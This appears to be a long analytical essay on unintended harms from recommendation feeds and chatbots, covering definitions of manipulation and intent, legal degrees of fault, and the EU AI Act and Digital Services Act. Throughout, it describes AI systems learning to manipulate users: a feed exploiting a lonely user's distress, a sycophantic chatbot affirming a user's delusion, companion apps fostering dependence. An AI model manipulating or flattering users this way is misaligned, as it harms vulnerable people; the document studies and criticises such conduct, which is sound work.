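Suppose a foreign propaganda office had invented the hostel rumour. The lie would be deliberate, but the platform would still not have wanted a riot. If 400 people follow the account that posted the rumour, the other 8,600 readers saw it because of the ranking and other users' shares. The propagandists are to blame for the riot, but the platform's contribution stays in the same cell, because slower spread would still have prevented the riot. The ranking may also be part of the reason the rumour exists. *Bridging Systems* (2023) notes that optimising for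 engagement can encourage people to create misleading or outrageous content.

The classification excludes harms that the system made no difference to, such as fraud by someone who emails the victim directly. It also excludes harms that the platform's owner wanted to happen.

Many harms have more than one source. The ranking may have favoured the hostel rumour because it drew angry comments. If so, the entry should list speed as the main source and the objective as a contributing one.

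The three questions can also mislead when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose Daniel's chatbot would have confirmed his belief even in a fresh conversation because of its training, and a chatbot trained to be candid would still have agreed with him after two weeks of doing so. The answer to every question is then "yes", which wrongly suggests that the system did no harm. The solution is to imagine removing both causes together, and to record both if Daniel would then have been all right.

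### Harms that appear only in aggregate

If a change to a feed raises the number of teenage users who develop an eating disorder from 100 to 110 in every 100,000, ten of those 110 would have stayed well without it, but nobody can tell which ten. This harm is visible only in statistics, but it falls on individual users because it consists entirely of their illnesses. The office with too many appeals is different, because each appeal may be harmless and the damage is to a service that everyone shares.

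*TASRA*, Critch and Russell's (2023) taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, counts harms to individuals as societal once they are widespread enough. Smuha keeps individual and societal harms separate, however many people are affected. Smuha's approach works better for sorting, because under *TASRA*'s a harm would change category as it spread, with no obvious point at which to move it. But the separation doesn't make harms to individuals less serious, since ten thousand cases like Ella's could matter more than a minor harm to the public.

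Harms of both kinds are easy to overlook. Smuha points out that individuals may never learn what happened to them, or may find their own loss too small to complain about. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), adds that many design decisions that are each lawful can do harm in combination, which makes the harm hard to trace to any one company. It divides the risks into effects on the information people receive, on how they judge it and on what they do. Ella's feed affected all three, so this division works better as a checklist than as a way of sorting cases.

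### Companies that learn of a harm and carry on

A harm's position on the three axes does not depend on what the company knew. If Facebook's 2018 ranking change made users angrier, that harm belongs in the same cell both before and after the company's researchers reported the problem.

Critch and Russell instead sort harms by accountability, so the case would change category over time. At launch it would count as "worse than expected", their term for a product that does harm by mistake. Once the company knew of the harm and allowed it to continue for the sake of another goal, the case would become "willful indifference". In the MIT repository, the same case would change from unintentional to intentional.

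Whether such a harm is still an accident is partly a dispute about words. In the discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on catastrophic risks from AI, Krueger (2023) wrote that "A known side-effect is not an accident." Rohin Shah replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that calling a problem "structural" suggests more strongly than "accident" that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents implies the solution is for developers to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

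The classification is clearer if it records separately when a company first had good evidence of a harm and what it did next. For Facebook, that record would begin with the users' complaints in the summer of 2018, a few months after the launch.

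## Whether manipulation requires intent

Critics often accuse feeds and chatbots of manipulating people, and some laws forbid manipulation. If manipulation has to be deliberate, the accusation doesn't apply to harms that nobody intended. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, and computer scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to test software for it.

An invented case helps compare their answers. Ruth has moved to a city where she knows nobody, and she opens a video app most evenings. The app's ranking system maximises viewing time. Its records show that she stays for an average of 40 minutes when the first few videos upset her and 25 minutes when they are cheerful, so the system starts most of her sessions with videos of accidents, illnesses and abandoned animals. The system has no label for loneliness, and nobody at the company knows about the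 pattern. Ruth assumes she is seeing whatever is popular. She usually goes to bed feeling worse.

### Accounts that require an intention

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to lead people astray. The manipulator intends someone to violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion, for example by believing something false or feeling guilty about nothing. On this view, a scammer who poses as a relative in a text message is manipulative, but Ruth's feed is not, because nobody was trying to lead her astray.

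Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that this account misses manipulation by people who do not know what they are doing. Some A/B testing tools install the winning design automatically. A shop owner who uses one may want only more sales, but the winning design may be a dark pattern, an interface that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Customers then face the same dark pattern as if the owner had designed it.

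Ruth's case raises another difficulty, which would remain even if an engineer had upset her on purpose. If the videos truthfully show sad events, sadness is a fitting response, so it is hard to say what mistake she is making. The mistake may be her desire to keep watching, but somebody would have to decide what she ought to want before calling that desire a mistake.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. This comes closer to describing Ruth's evenings. The system exploits her loneliness without her knowledge, so her case meets every part of the definition except intention.

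Requiring manipulation to be covert also causes problems. Klenk points out that people struggling to cancel a subscription that the company has made tiresome to leave often know exactly what is happening. A definition based on secrecy also shifts some of the burden to the victims, because the manipulation ends once they notice it. Under this definition, if Ruth learned from the app that sad videos kept her watching, it would no longer be manipulating her, even if she still could not stop.

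Marcia Baron takes a middle position, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. In her view, manipulators must intend to achieve some aim but need only be reckless about how they achieve it. The company wanted Ruth's time. Baron could call its managers manipulative if they realised that the system might get it by upsetting people and did not check, but probably not if the possibility never occurred to them.

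Researchers who include intent in their definition of manipulation may be unable to observe it. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, but their count of manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies cannot show whether any were deliberate.

### Manipulation as indifference

Klenk proposes a definition of manipulation that does not require an intention to mislead. Influence is manipulative when it is aimed at being effective and the method is not chosen to reveal reasons to the person. Accidental influence does not count, but software's function can count as an aim. By this definition, Ruth's feed manipulates her. The system picked the videos because they keep her watching, and it would have picked them whether or not they gave her a good reason to stay up.

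But a system that picks comedies because they keep Ruth watching is equally indifferent to her reasons, and she might be grateful for the comedies. It is also unclear what revealing reasons means for someone who only wants to relax. Klenk accepts that the idea needs more work and that generative AI might be manipulative by nature, in which case the label could not separate good uses from bad. One suggested check is to compare a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. In Ruth's case, somebody would first have to design a feed that reveals reasons, and people would disagree about what belonged in it.

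### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues do not settle on one definition. They describe four marks of manipulation, which different definitions combine in different ways.

A system has an incentive to change a person's behaviour or state of mind if doing so would increase its reward in training. Ruth's feed has this incentive if her distress makes her watch longer. But a system with too little data or training may never discover that it can increase its reward this way, so an incentive does not prove that manipulation is taking place.

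Intent, in their sense, separates a systematic pattern from an accident. In its first week with Ruth, the system may have shown her a sad video only because it was trying out different kinds. They use this kind of exploration to argue that a definition without intent would be too broad, since it could count harm done once by chance as manipulation. By the thirtieth evening of sad videos, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

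Ruth's ignorance makes the influence covert, but it is unclear how much she would need to know for it to stop being covert. She may know that the app personalises her feed without knowing what it has learned about her. Asking her what she knows is unreliable, because the question may suggest the answer. Carroll, Chan and colleagues classify influence as coercion if people notice it but do not agree to it. That label seems wrong for Ruth, who could close the app at any time.

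To decide whether a feed harms a user, an investigator has to compare her evenings on it with an alternative, such as a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all. If she would otherwise have watched distressing news on television, the feed may have done little harm. The choice of comparison is partly a value judgement.

*Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on authenticity, suggests asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform next month and, later, whether they approve of how they have changed. Clicks cannot answer these questions, which is why the paper argues that recommendation systems set people against their own considered wishes "by design". If a user said she would rather not have a feed like hers, the company would have evidence of a problem without proving that anyone intended it.

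### Would all persuasion count?

A definition without intent could count every effective influence as manipulation, including legitimate ones. People dress up for job interviews because it works, even though their clothes are not a reason to hire them. Shocking pictures of the effects of smoking are meant to put smokers off, but may tell them nothing new. Software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is useful only if it changes what the pupil believes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that harmful manipulation is difficult to separate from legitimate influence.

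One reply is that Klenk's definition does not count a method as manipulative if it was chosen to reveal reasons. A health agency that uses a picture of a diseased lung because it makes a real danger vivid is giving smokers a reason to stop, while an agency that would have used any picture that tested well is not. One of two identical posters could therefore be manipulative and the other not, and an auditor could not tell which from the posters alone. Klenk accepts a similar result for speech, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder.

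Another reply is based on consent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that people can ask a system to influence them, for instance by getting them to learn more mathematics. Ruth accepted the app's terms, but she did not ask it to upset her.

A third possibility is to accept the wide definition and deny that manipulation is always wrong. Calling influence manipulative would then mean only that it needs a justification. This is reasonable in ethics but awkward in law, since a ban on all indifferent influence would cover much ordinary advertising. Requiring harm would narrow the ban better than requiring intent. A harm requirement would exclude the smart jacket but could still include Ruth's feed, which is just as bad for her whether or not anyone planned it.

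### Testing software for intent

Several researchers define intent by what an agent would have done in different circumstances, so that the definition can apply to software without assuming it has a mind. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. In the paper's example, Louis bombs a restaurant table to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would have planted the bomb even if it could not affect Sibella, so he did not intend to kill her. But if he would gain enough from either death alone, he would still have planted the bomb had it been unable to affect one of them, and the test would wrongly imply that he intended neither death. The full definition therefore uses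 the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the action.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this by counting an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. To test whether Ruth's feed intends to distress her, we can suppose that she will be distressed whatever it shows her and ask whether the upsetting videos still get more viewing time, which depends on why she keeps watching.

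| Situation | Viewing time after upsetting videos | Viewing time after cheerful videos |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Distressed either way, and distress keeps her watching | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Distressed either way, but suspense keeps her watching | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |

Suppose Ruth would be distressed whichever videos she watched. If distress is what keeps her watching, the upsetting videos would then lose their advantage over the others. Her distress was the system's means of gaining viewing time, so it counts as intended. If she keeps watching because the upsetting videos are suspenseful, they would keep their advantage, and her distress is a side effect, although she feels just as bad.

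A company cannot guarantee that a real user will be distressed, so it would have to run the test on simulated users and see whether the system changed its behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a similar comparison to define user tampering. However, a real system might not change its behaviour only because it was poorly trained. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reliably reveals intent if the system always finds the best response to a change, which few commercial systems are likely to do.

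An examiner would need to know the system's strategy as well as its objective. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation system whose user will watch either a preferred genre or anything addictive. The system earns the same score whether it matches the user's taste or always supplies addictive content, so an examiner cannot tell from the objective which strategy it follows.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law to define direct intent. An agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. A feed that records viewing time but has no measure of mood might meet these conditions for longer viewing but not for distress. A company could then avoid a finding of intent by ensuring that its system never measured distress. Foresight is also hard to establish,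 since some reinforcement learning systems do not explicitly predict the results of their actions.

All these tests depend on how the examiner describes the situation. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cases, someone diverts a runaway trolley into a man because hitting him will stop it from killing five others. Whether that person intends the man's death depends on whether the examiner treats the collision and the death as separate events. Similarly, an examiner who treated Ruth's distress and her suspense as a single reaction would conclude that the feed intended her distress in either case.

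### Degrees of fault

Finding intent in software would not settle who was to blame. Carroll, Chan and colleagues insist that such a finding does not absolve the designers. Ashton points to a gap in criminal law. Helping someone commit a crime is an offence, but software cannot legally commit a crime, so its owner cannot be an accessory. Intent in the software may still be useful evidence of what the owner knew.

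Law distinguishes several degrees of fault. The table follows Ashton's account, which draws on the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law.

| Degree | What it requires | How it could apply to Ruth's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aiming at the result | Managers decide to upset lonely users to keep them watching |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | A study shows that the ranking will upset them, and managers release it for other reasons |
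| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A researcher warns that it might, and managers release it without checking |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Nobody thinks of testing for it |
| Liability without fault | Causing the harm | The company tests carefully and misses it |

These categories are harder to apply when a product has many users. Suppose a ranking change makes one user in 100,000 seriously ill. A company with a million users should expect ten cases, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. The company is practically certain to harm somebody, just as a carmaker can be practically certain that somebody will die in one of its cars. That certainty looks like knowledge, but recklessness seems the better category for both, because it depends on whether the risk was justified.

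Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to measure blame that does not depend on intent. They compare what the agent did with an alternative:

blame = extra probability of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost serves as an excuse. Suppose a gentler ranking would reduce the chance that Ruth ends an evening distressed from 30% to 10%, but would cost the company $2 million. If N is $10 million, the degree of blame is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If N is $2.5 million, the degree of blame falls to 0.04. When a company rejects a fix as too expensive, people are arguing about the right value of N, which the formula does not supply.

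The probabilities need not be the ones the agent believed. In the paper's example, a lazy doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about patients with heart disease, and one of them dies. The doctor sincerely thought the drug was safe, but on the paper's account the decision is judged by the probabilities a doctor who had read the warnings would have used.

### Companies that were warned

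Describing a harm as "without intent" rules out only purpose, the highest degree of fault. It does not by itself excuse a company, especially one whose own researchers had warned it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He is plainly to blame for destroying the car, even though he does not intend to.

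Criminal law sometimes treats a virtually certain side effect as intended, a category called oblique intent. Someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance can be guilty of murdering the passengers, even if killing them was not the aim. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds this category to the formal tests of intent, because under a narrow definition unacceptable outcomes can count as mere "unintended side-effects".

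Facebook's fault for its 2018 ranking change probably grew over time. If the company did not foresee the effects, it was at most negligent at launch. But leaving most of the system in place two years later, after its researchers had warned it, looks at least reckless. OpenAI's sycophantic update is harder to classify. The company had discussed the risk beforehand, which suggests recklessness, but if it thought the risk was small, its failure to test for sycophancy was closer to negligence. These are moral judgements, and a court with more evidence might reach different conclusions.

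A warning counts only if it concerns roughly the harm that occurred. Meta spent thousands of hours testing its celebrity chatbots before launching them in 2023, and Krook infers from this that it was aware of the harms of chatbots. The tests were meant to keep the chatbots away from "iffy topics", so they show that Meta foresaw some dangers, but not that it foresaw emotional manipulation, which Krook describes as less widely known.

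If being warned of harm increases a company's fault, the company has a reason to stop its researchers from looking for it. Some courts have treated wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of knowledge, as equivalent to knowledge. A company that never thinks to look may still be negligent.

A warning can turn a side effect into an intended result. Suppose researchers tell the managers of Ruth's app that distress itself keeps lonely people watching, and the managers keep the ranking to get the extra minutes. They may sincerely prefer that Ruth watch for just as long in a good mood. But without her distress there would be no extra minutes, and so no reason to keep the ranking. Ashton's definitions treat a necessary means to an intended end as intended too. In 1960 an English court similarly concluded that a man who had bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public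 official.

The managers would then be intentionally and covertly exploiting Ruth's loneliness, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition would apply to them. The definition would not have applied the day before the researchers' report, although Ruth's feed was the same.

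## What the EU ban on manipulative AI covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI, including harmful manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) contains the rule on manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) protects children and some other vulnerable groups.

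Much of the ban's wording is open to interpretation. The most detailed official reading is *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

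The ban applies only if a case meets all its conditions. The first is that somebody must place an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it, even if the service is free. A feed ranked by a trained model would normally count as an AI system, since the European Commission uses personalised recommendations as an example of an AI system at work. The Act exempts research before a product's release but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company could hardly claim the exemption for an A/B test on its users.

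The system must also use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. An image that flashes by too quickly to notice is subliminal. The European Commission says manipulative techniques "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique can be manipulative even if people notice it, because they may still be unable to resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

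The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, wording that closely parallels consumer law. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An authority can act before this happens if it is reasonably likely. It would normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond, but the European Commission allows it to consider a particular individual when the influence is highly personalised. This matters for chatbots because a reply that most people would dismiss may be dangerous to the person who receives it.

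The distorted behaviour must then cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Bruises would not normally count as significant, but lasting harm usually would, and brief harm might if it keeps recurring.

Finally, there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour, and from the behaviour to the harm. The guidelines exclude harm from outside causes that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as depression brought on by events in the user's private life.

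The bans apply only to harm that comes about through somebody's behaviour, which excludes some very serious abuses. The European Commission's first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), concluded that neither rule covered AI systems that make fake nude images of real people, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The EU closed this gap by amending the Act to ban the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*, a summary by the law firm ECIJA. The Commission's reasoning would also exclude a feed that worsened a reader's mood without affecting any decision, although the decision to keep scrolling might count.

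### How "effect" entered the law

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only systems intended to change behaviour, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. After amendments from the European Parliament, the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and systems that distort behaviour without being intended to.

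Under the original proposal, a company could have defended itself by showing that it never meant to change anyone's behaviour. The word "effect" removes that defence, at least for this element of the ban. A company that only wanted people to watch for longer could still break the law if its methods led them into harmful decisions it had not planned.

### Children and other vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) applies when an AI system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", whatever technique it uses. As before, the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. But nobody has to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect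 themselves.

The European Commission's examples include a game that studies how each child plays and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive use. Another service uses similar rewards to keep young people dependent on it, which the Commission associates with anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm. The Commission distinguishes these from legitimate efforts to increase engagement that respect children's autonomy and safety. Most difficult cases will fall between the two, since a company can make a feed hard to leave without deciding to make children dependent.

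The examples also show that what a company knows can matter even when its intent does not. If biased training data lead a system to treat poor people worse, the Commission would not automatically call this exploitation, but it would if the company knew that the system was unlawfully discriminating and likely to cause serious harm, and did not correct it. By the same reasoning, an internal warning about a feed's harm to children would be important evidence.

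The Commission specifically excludes loneliness from the short list of vulnerabilities, because anyone can be lonely. Ruth, the newcomer whose feed kept her watching by showing her upsetting videos, would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which can cover exploiting other weaknesses if the technique is manipulative.

### Accidents and precautions

The European Commission states that an AI system can break the ban "without any human intending" it to manipulate. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because the people rating its replies reward them. The second route closely matches the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where training on users' approval taught a model to encourage drug use.

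However, the Commission would not treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It suggests clear information about what the system can and cannot do, user controls, testing before release, and safety practices that meet industry standards. An authority would therefore focus less on what the company intended than on what harm it could have foreseen and what it did about it, which is close to the test for negligence.

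OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how such an inquiry might go. An authority would weigh the company's failure to test the update for sycophancy, although such tests already existed, against its decision to begin withdrawing the update within days. The authority would still have to show that the flattery had distorted people's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm.

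The Commission does not define "incidental". One bizarre chatbot reply in a million conversations seems incidental, but a habit that training reliably produces does not, even if it surprises the chatbot's developers.

### Slow harm, advertising and chatbot errors

A single video or reply rarely does serious harm, so it matters whether an authority can consider the combined effect of many. The European Commission accepts that psychological harm can accumulate and may not be apparent at first, and it counts cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant. In one example, a companion app uses human-like emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could eventually lead to suicidal behaviour.

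The Commission does not regard personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, but it objects to a system that secretly infers people's emotions to offer them a higher price when they are most likely to pay it. It treats recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users can control it. A music service may detect a listener's mood and choose songs to suit it, as long as it avoids playing too many depressing ones.

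Few social media feeds are as transparent as the Commission's model of persuasion calls for. But a feed can fall short of that model and still be legal, because a lack of transparency does not make it manipulative in law.

Chatbots sometimes invent facts (hallucination). The Commission would not necessarily call this deception, especially if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, and the chatbot is neither designed for nor used in sensitive areas such as health or elections. The last condition may be hard for a general-purpose chatbot to meet, because people ask it about their health even if the company doesn't encourage it.

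It is less clear how the ban applies to a chatbot that flatters users. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, classify sycophancy as a type of hallucination and argue that EU rules deal poorly with distortions subtler than factual errors. A company could use that classification to argue that a sycophantic reply was an ordinary technical error, like a wrong date. But chatbots often learn to flatter from users' ratings, which don't teach them to give wrong dates. The Commission's example of manipulation learned from human feedback is therefore the better comparison.

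### The dispute over "purposefully"

Some legal scholars read "purposefully" as keeping a requirement of intent. The legislators could have written just "manipulative techniques", so the extra word presumably means something. On this reading, "effect" does not make "purposefully" redundant, because "purposefully" describes the technique and "effect" describes its result.

Suppose a company designs a companion app to sound hurt whenever a user says goodbye, hoping to keep users on the app a few minutes longer each day. Some users become so attached that they stop going to work. The company intended the technique but not the result. The ban would cover this case even if "purposefully" requires intent. Under that reading, it would not cover an app that had learned to sound hurt by itself, unless the behaviour also counted as subliminal or deceptive.

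The European Commission reads the text differently. It points out that Article 5 prohibits AI systems that deploy certain techniques, so the system itself may be doing the manipulating. The objective may also be either the company's or the system's, and it can be implicit, without anyone having programmed it. This resembles Klenk's philosophical account, in which software's function can count as an aim. The Commission also treats deceptive techniques as a separate category that need not be "purposefully" deceptive, although grammatically the word could apply to both manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate.

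The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since people need as much protection from a chatbot that has learned to manipulate them as from one designed to. Requiring human intent would also give companies a reason not to find out what their systems had learned. But under the Commission's reading, the word "purposefully" adds little. The Commission's view that courts should interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines, could also be used to argue against this reading.

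The dispute may take years to resolve. An early 2026 instalment of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under the bans. In May 2026 the European Commission noted that countries were still appointing the authorities responsible, and gave 2 August 2026 as the date on which the enforcement rules would begin to apply. (The Future of Privacy Forum gives a date a year earlier, which was the deadline for countries to choose their authorities.)

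### Three cases, element by element

The table applies Article 5(1)(a), as the Commission reads it, to the three cases from the classification of harms to show how the elements work together. Ella, 14, began skipping lunch after her feed filled with dieting videos. Daniel's chatbot agreed that passing number plates contained messages for him, and he left his job. A mistaken post about a stabbing reached 9,000 people in two hours, and a crowd attacked a hostel.

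| Element | Ella's feed | Daniel's chatbot | The hostel rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Yes | Yes | Yes, the ranking system |
| Prohibited technique | Doubtful | Probably, unless incidental | Probably not |
| Materially distorted behaviour | Possibly | Yes | Yes, but by the rumour |
| Significant harm | If she is likely to fall ill | Yes | Yes |
| Causal link | Plausible but contestable | Plausible | Not from a prohibited technique |
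| Likely result | Outside the ban | Covered if precautions were poor | Outside the ban |

The weakest part of Ella's case is the claim that the app used a manipulative technique. It showed her more of what she watched. If that alone were manipulative, the ban would cover nearly every recommendation system in Europe. An authority would need more, such as evidence that the system had learned to target her worries about her body.

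Article 5(1)(b) gives her a better chance, because she is a child and nobody has to identify a manipulative technique. The authority would have to show that the feed exploited a vulnerability due to her age, rather than simply responding to her interest in dieting. Its case would be much stronger if the company had ignored a report by its own researchers that the feed was drawing teenagers into such videos. Skipping a few lunches might not count as significant harm, but the law also covers harm that is reasonably likely, and the Commission recommends particular caution with children.

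The company could also blame Ella's friends or the magazines she reads. That might not defeat the claim, because the link only has to be plausible, which is a lower standard than a scientist would require. Krook cites a British coroner's finding that a recommendation system contributed to a teenager's death by showing her material about self-harm. This suggests an official inquiry can trace harm to a feed, though a coroner does not decide whether a company broke the law.

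Daniel's chatbot is the strongest candidate for the ban. It repeatedly told him something false, and if training on users' approval had taught it to agree with them, the Commission's account of unintended manipulation fits well. He made decisions that he probably wouldn't have made otherwise, and both he and his sister suffered. An authority could use the chat history to trace how his beliefs changed from message to message.

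The company's best defence is that the chatbot's agreement with Daniel was incidental and that it took proper precautions. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would be a weak precaution, since Daniel already believed the mistake. Testing how the chatbot responds to delusional users over long conversations would be stronger. The company might also argue that he was already becoming ill, but 600 messages about number plates should have made some of the danger foreseeable. If a court decided that "purposefully" requires human intent, an authority would probably have to argue instead that the replies were deceptive.

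Article 5(1)(b) would help Daniel only if he had a disability, which the Commission takes to mean a long-term impairment. Two weeks of poor sleep would not qualify, though an existing psychotic illness might.

The rumour case does not meet the ban's requirement on technique, even though the rumour led to visible violence. The resident who wrote the post made an honest mistake and did not use AI to write it. An authority could argue that the ranking system was deceptive because it showed false information to thousands of people, but the system would have promoted a true report of a stabbing in the same way. If this counted as deception, almost any widely shared falsehood could be a breach.

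The result could be different if AI had also written the lie and chosen its readers. The European Commission's example is a chatbot that targets vulnerable social or economic groups with misinformation or hate speech, possibly leading to violence. Article 5(1)(b) could cover that. The two injured hostel residents would count as victims even if they had never used the chatbot, because the ban also protects people from others whose behaviour the chatbot has distorted.

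### Whether the ban is too narrow

Krook argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent the harm that long conversations with chatbots can do. A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. He accepts that the law covers cumulative harm but doubts that this will be enough. He also has little confidence in the Act's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are machines, because people can become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial. He cites evidence that labels may even increase their trust.

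The Commission's guidelines address part of this criticism, since their companion app example describes much the same process. The ban is still difficult to apply in practice, because someone has to notice the pattern, obtain the conversations and show that the person would have acted differently without them. The Future of Privacy Forum also says the ban has a high threshold and some highly subjective elements.

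The ban is even harder to apply to harm spread thinly over a large population. Harm can be more significant when it affects more people, but the European Commission also requires a significant effect on individuals in each case. If a feed made ten million people slightly angrier at their neighbours, the harm to each person might be too small for the ban to apply. Broader damage to society can strengthen a case but does not seem to be enough by itself.

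When the European Commission reviewed the bans, it considered requests to address addictive design and companion chatbots more explicitly. It concluded that the existing rules already covered the most harmful addictive designs and might cover some of the chatbots, and it decided to keep watching both. Most of the national governments taking part in the discussion saw no need for changes yet. Part of the Commission's evidence came from a database of AI incidents compiled mainly from news reports. The news seldom covers a teenager who gradually stops eating lunch, so the database is a poor way to find cases like Ella's.

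There are nevertheless good reasons to keep an outright ban narrow. The law has to leave room for advertising, political argument and health campaigns, all of which try to change what people do. A ban on any AI system that influences people unintentionally would be almost impossible to obey, because a company cannot foresee every response to every recommendation. Such a ban could also stop useful products. The Commission considers it lawful, for example, for a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts.

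The requirement of significant harm largely keeps acceptable influence, such as the smoking chatbot and ordinary advertising, outside the ban without a requirement of intent. The ban can still cover Daniel's chatbot. If courts add a requirement of human intent, they will exclude systems that learn on their own to manipulate people, which existing fraud laws are least likely to cover. A wider ban would not help much with the hostel rumour, because the problem there was how fast an ordinary mistake spread. Rules that make platforms assess and reduce such risks, like those in the EU's Digital Services Act, suit that case better.

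## EU rules on platform risks and addictive design

The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if an authority can identify a forbidden technique. The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), the EU's main law on online platforms, instead requires the largest platforms to look for harm that their services might do and take steps to reduce it. A company that neglects this breaks the law even if it meant no harm. Under consumer law, a court can also stop an unfair business practice without proof of intent.

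In 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok and Meta of failing to deal with addictive design, meaning features such as infinite scroll and autoplay that keep people using an app for longer than they would choose on reflection. In November it proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act.

### The main duties

Some duties in the Digital Services Act apply to all online platforms except those run by small companies. Others apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the table calls "largest".

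| Article | Who must comply | What they must do | Source of harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | Avoid interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free choice | Objective |
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the main ranking criteria and any way to change them | Objective |
| 28 | Online platforms open to minors | Protect minors' privacy, safety and security | Objective and personal loop |
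| 34 and 35 | Largest | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them | All three |
| 36 | Largest | Respond to a crisis when the Commission requires it | Speed |
| 38 | Largest | Offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling | Personal loop |

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act deals with dark patterns. The Act's preamble describes these as practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a design could count even if a platform chose it because it won an A/B test and nobody intended the distortion. In December 2025 the Commission fined X partly under this article, because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account. But Article 25 excludes practices that consumer law or data protection law already covers, so it doesn't apply to many of the commercial tricks it seems to describe.

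Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act give users information and a choice. A platform can comply with Article 27 by explaining that it ranks posts by predicted comments, even if most of those comments are insults. Article 38 helps people who choose the feed without profiling (the use of personal data to predict someone's interests), but the platform does not have to make that feed the default. A feed without profiling can also favour engagement. For example, a feed that showed everyone in Europe the day's most-commented posts would involve no profiling but might consist largely of arguments.

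Article 28 leaves platforms to work out what protection minors need, with the help of guidelines from the European Commission. In July 2026 the Commission relied on these guidelines in preliminary findings about TikTok. It wants TikTok to make posts on minors' "public" accounts visible by default only to people the minor has accepted, and to stop recommending minors' posts to other users. These changes would protect minors from strangers but would not alter what minors see in their own feeds.

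### Assessing and reducing systemic risk

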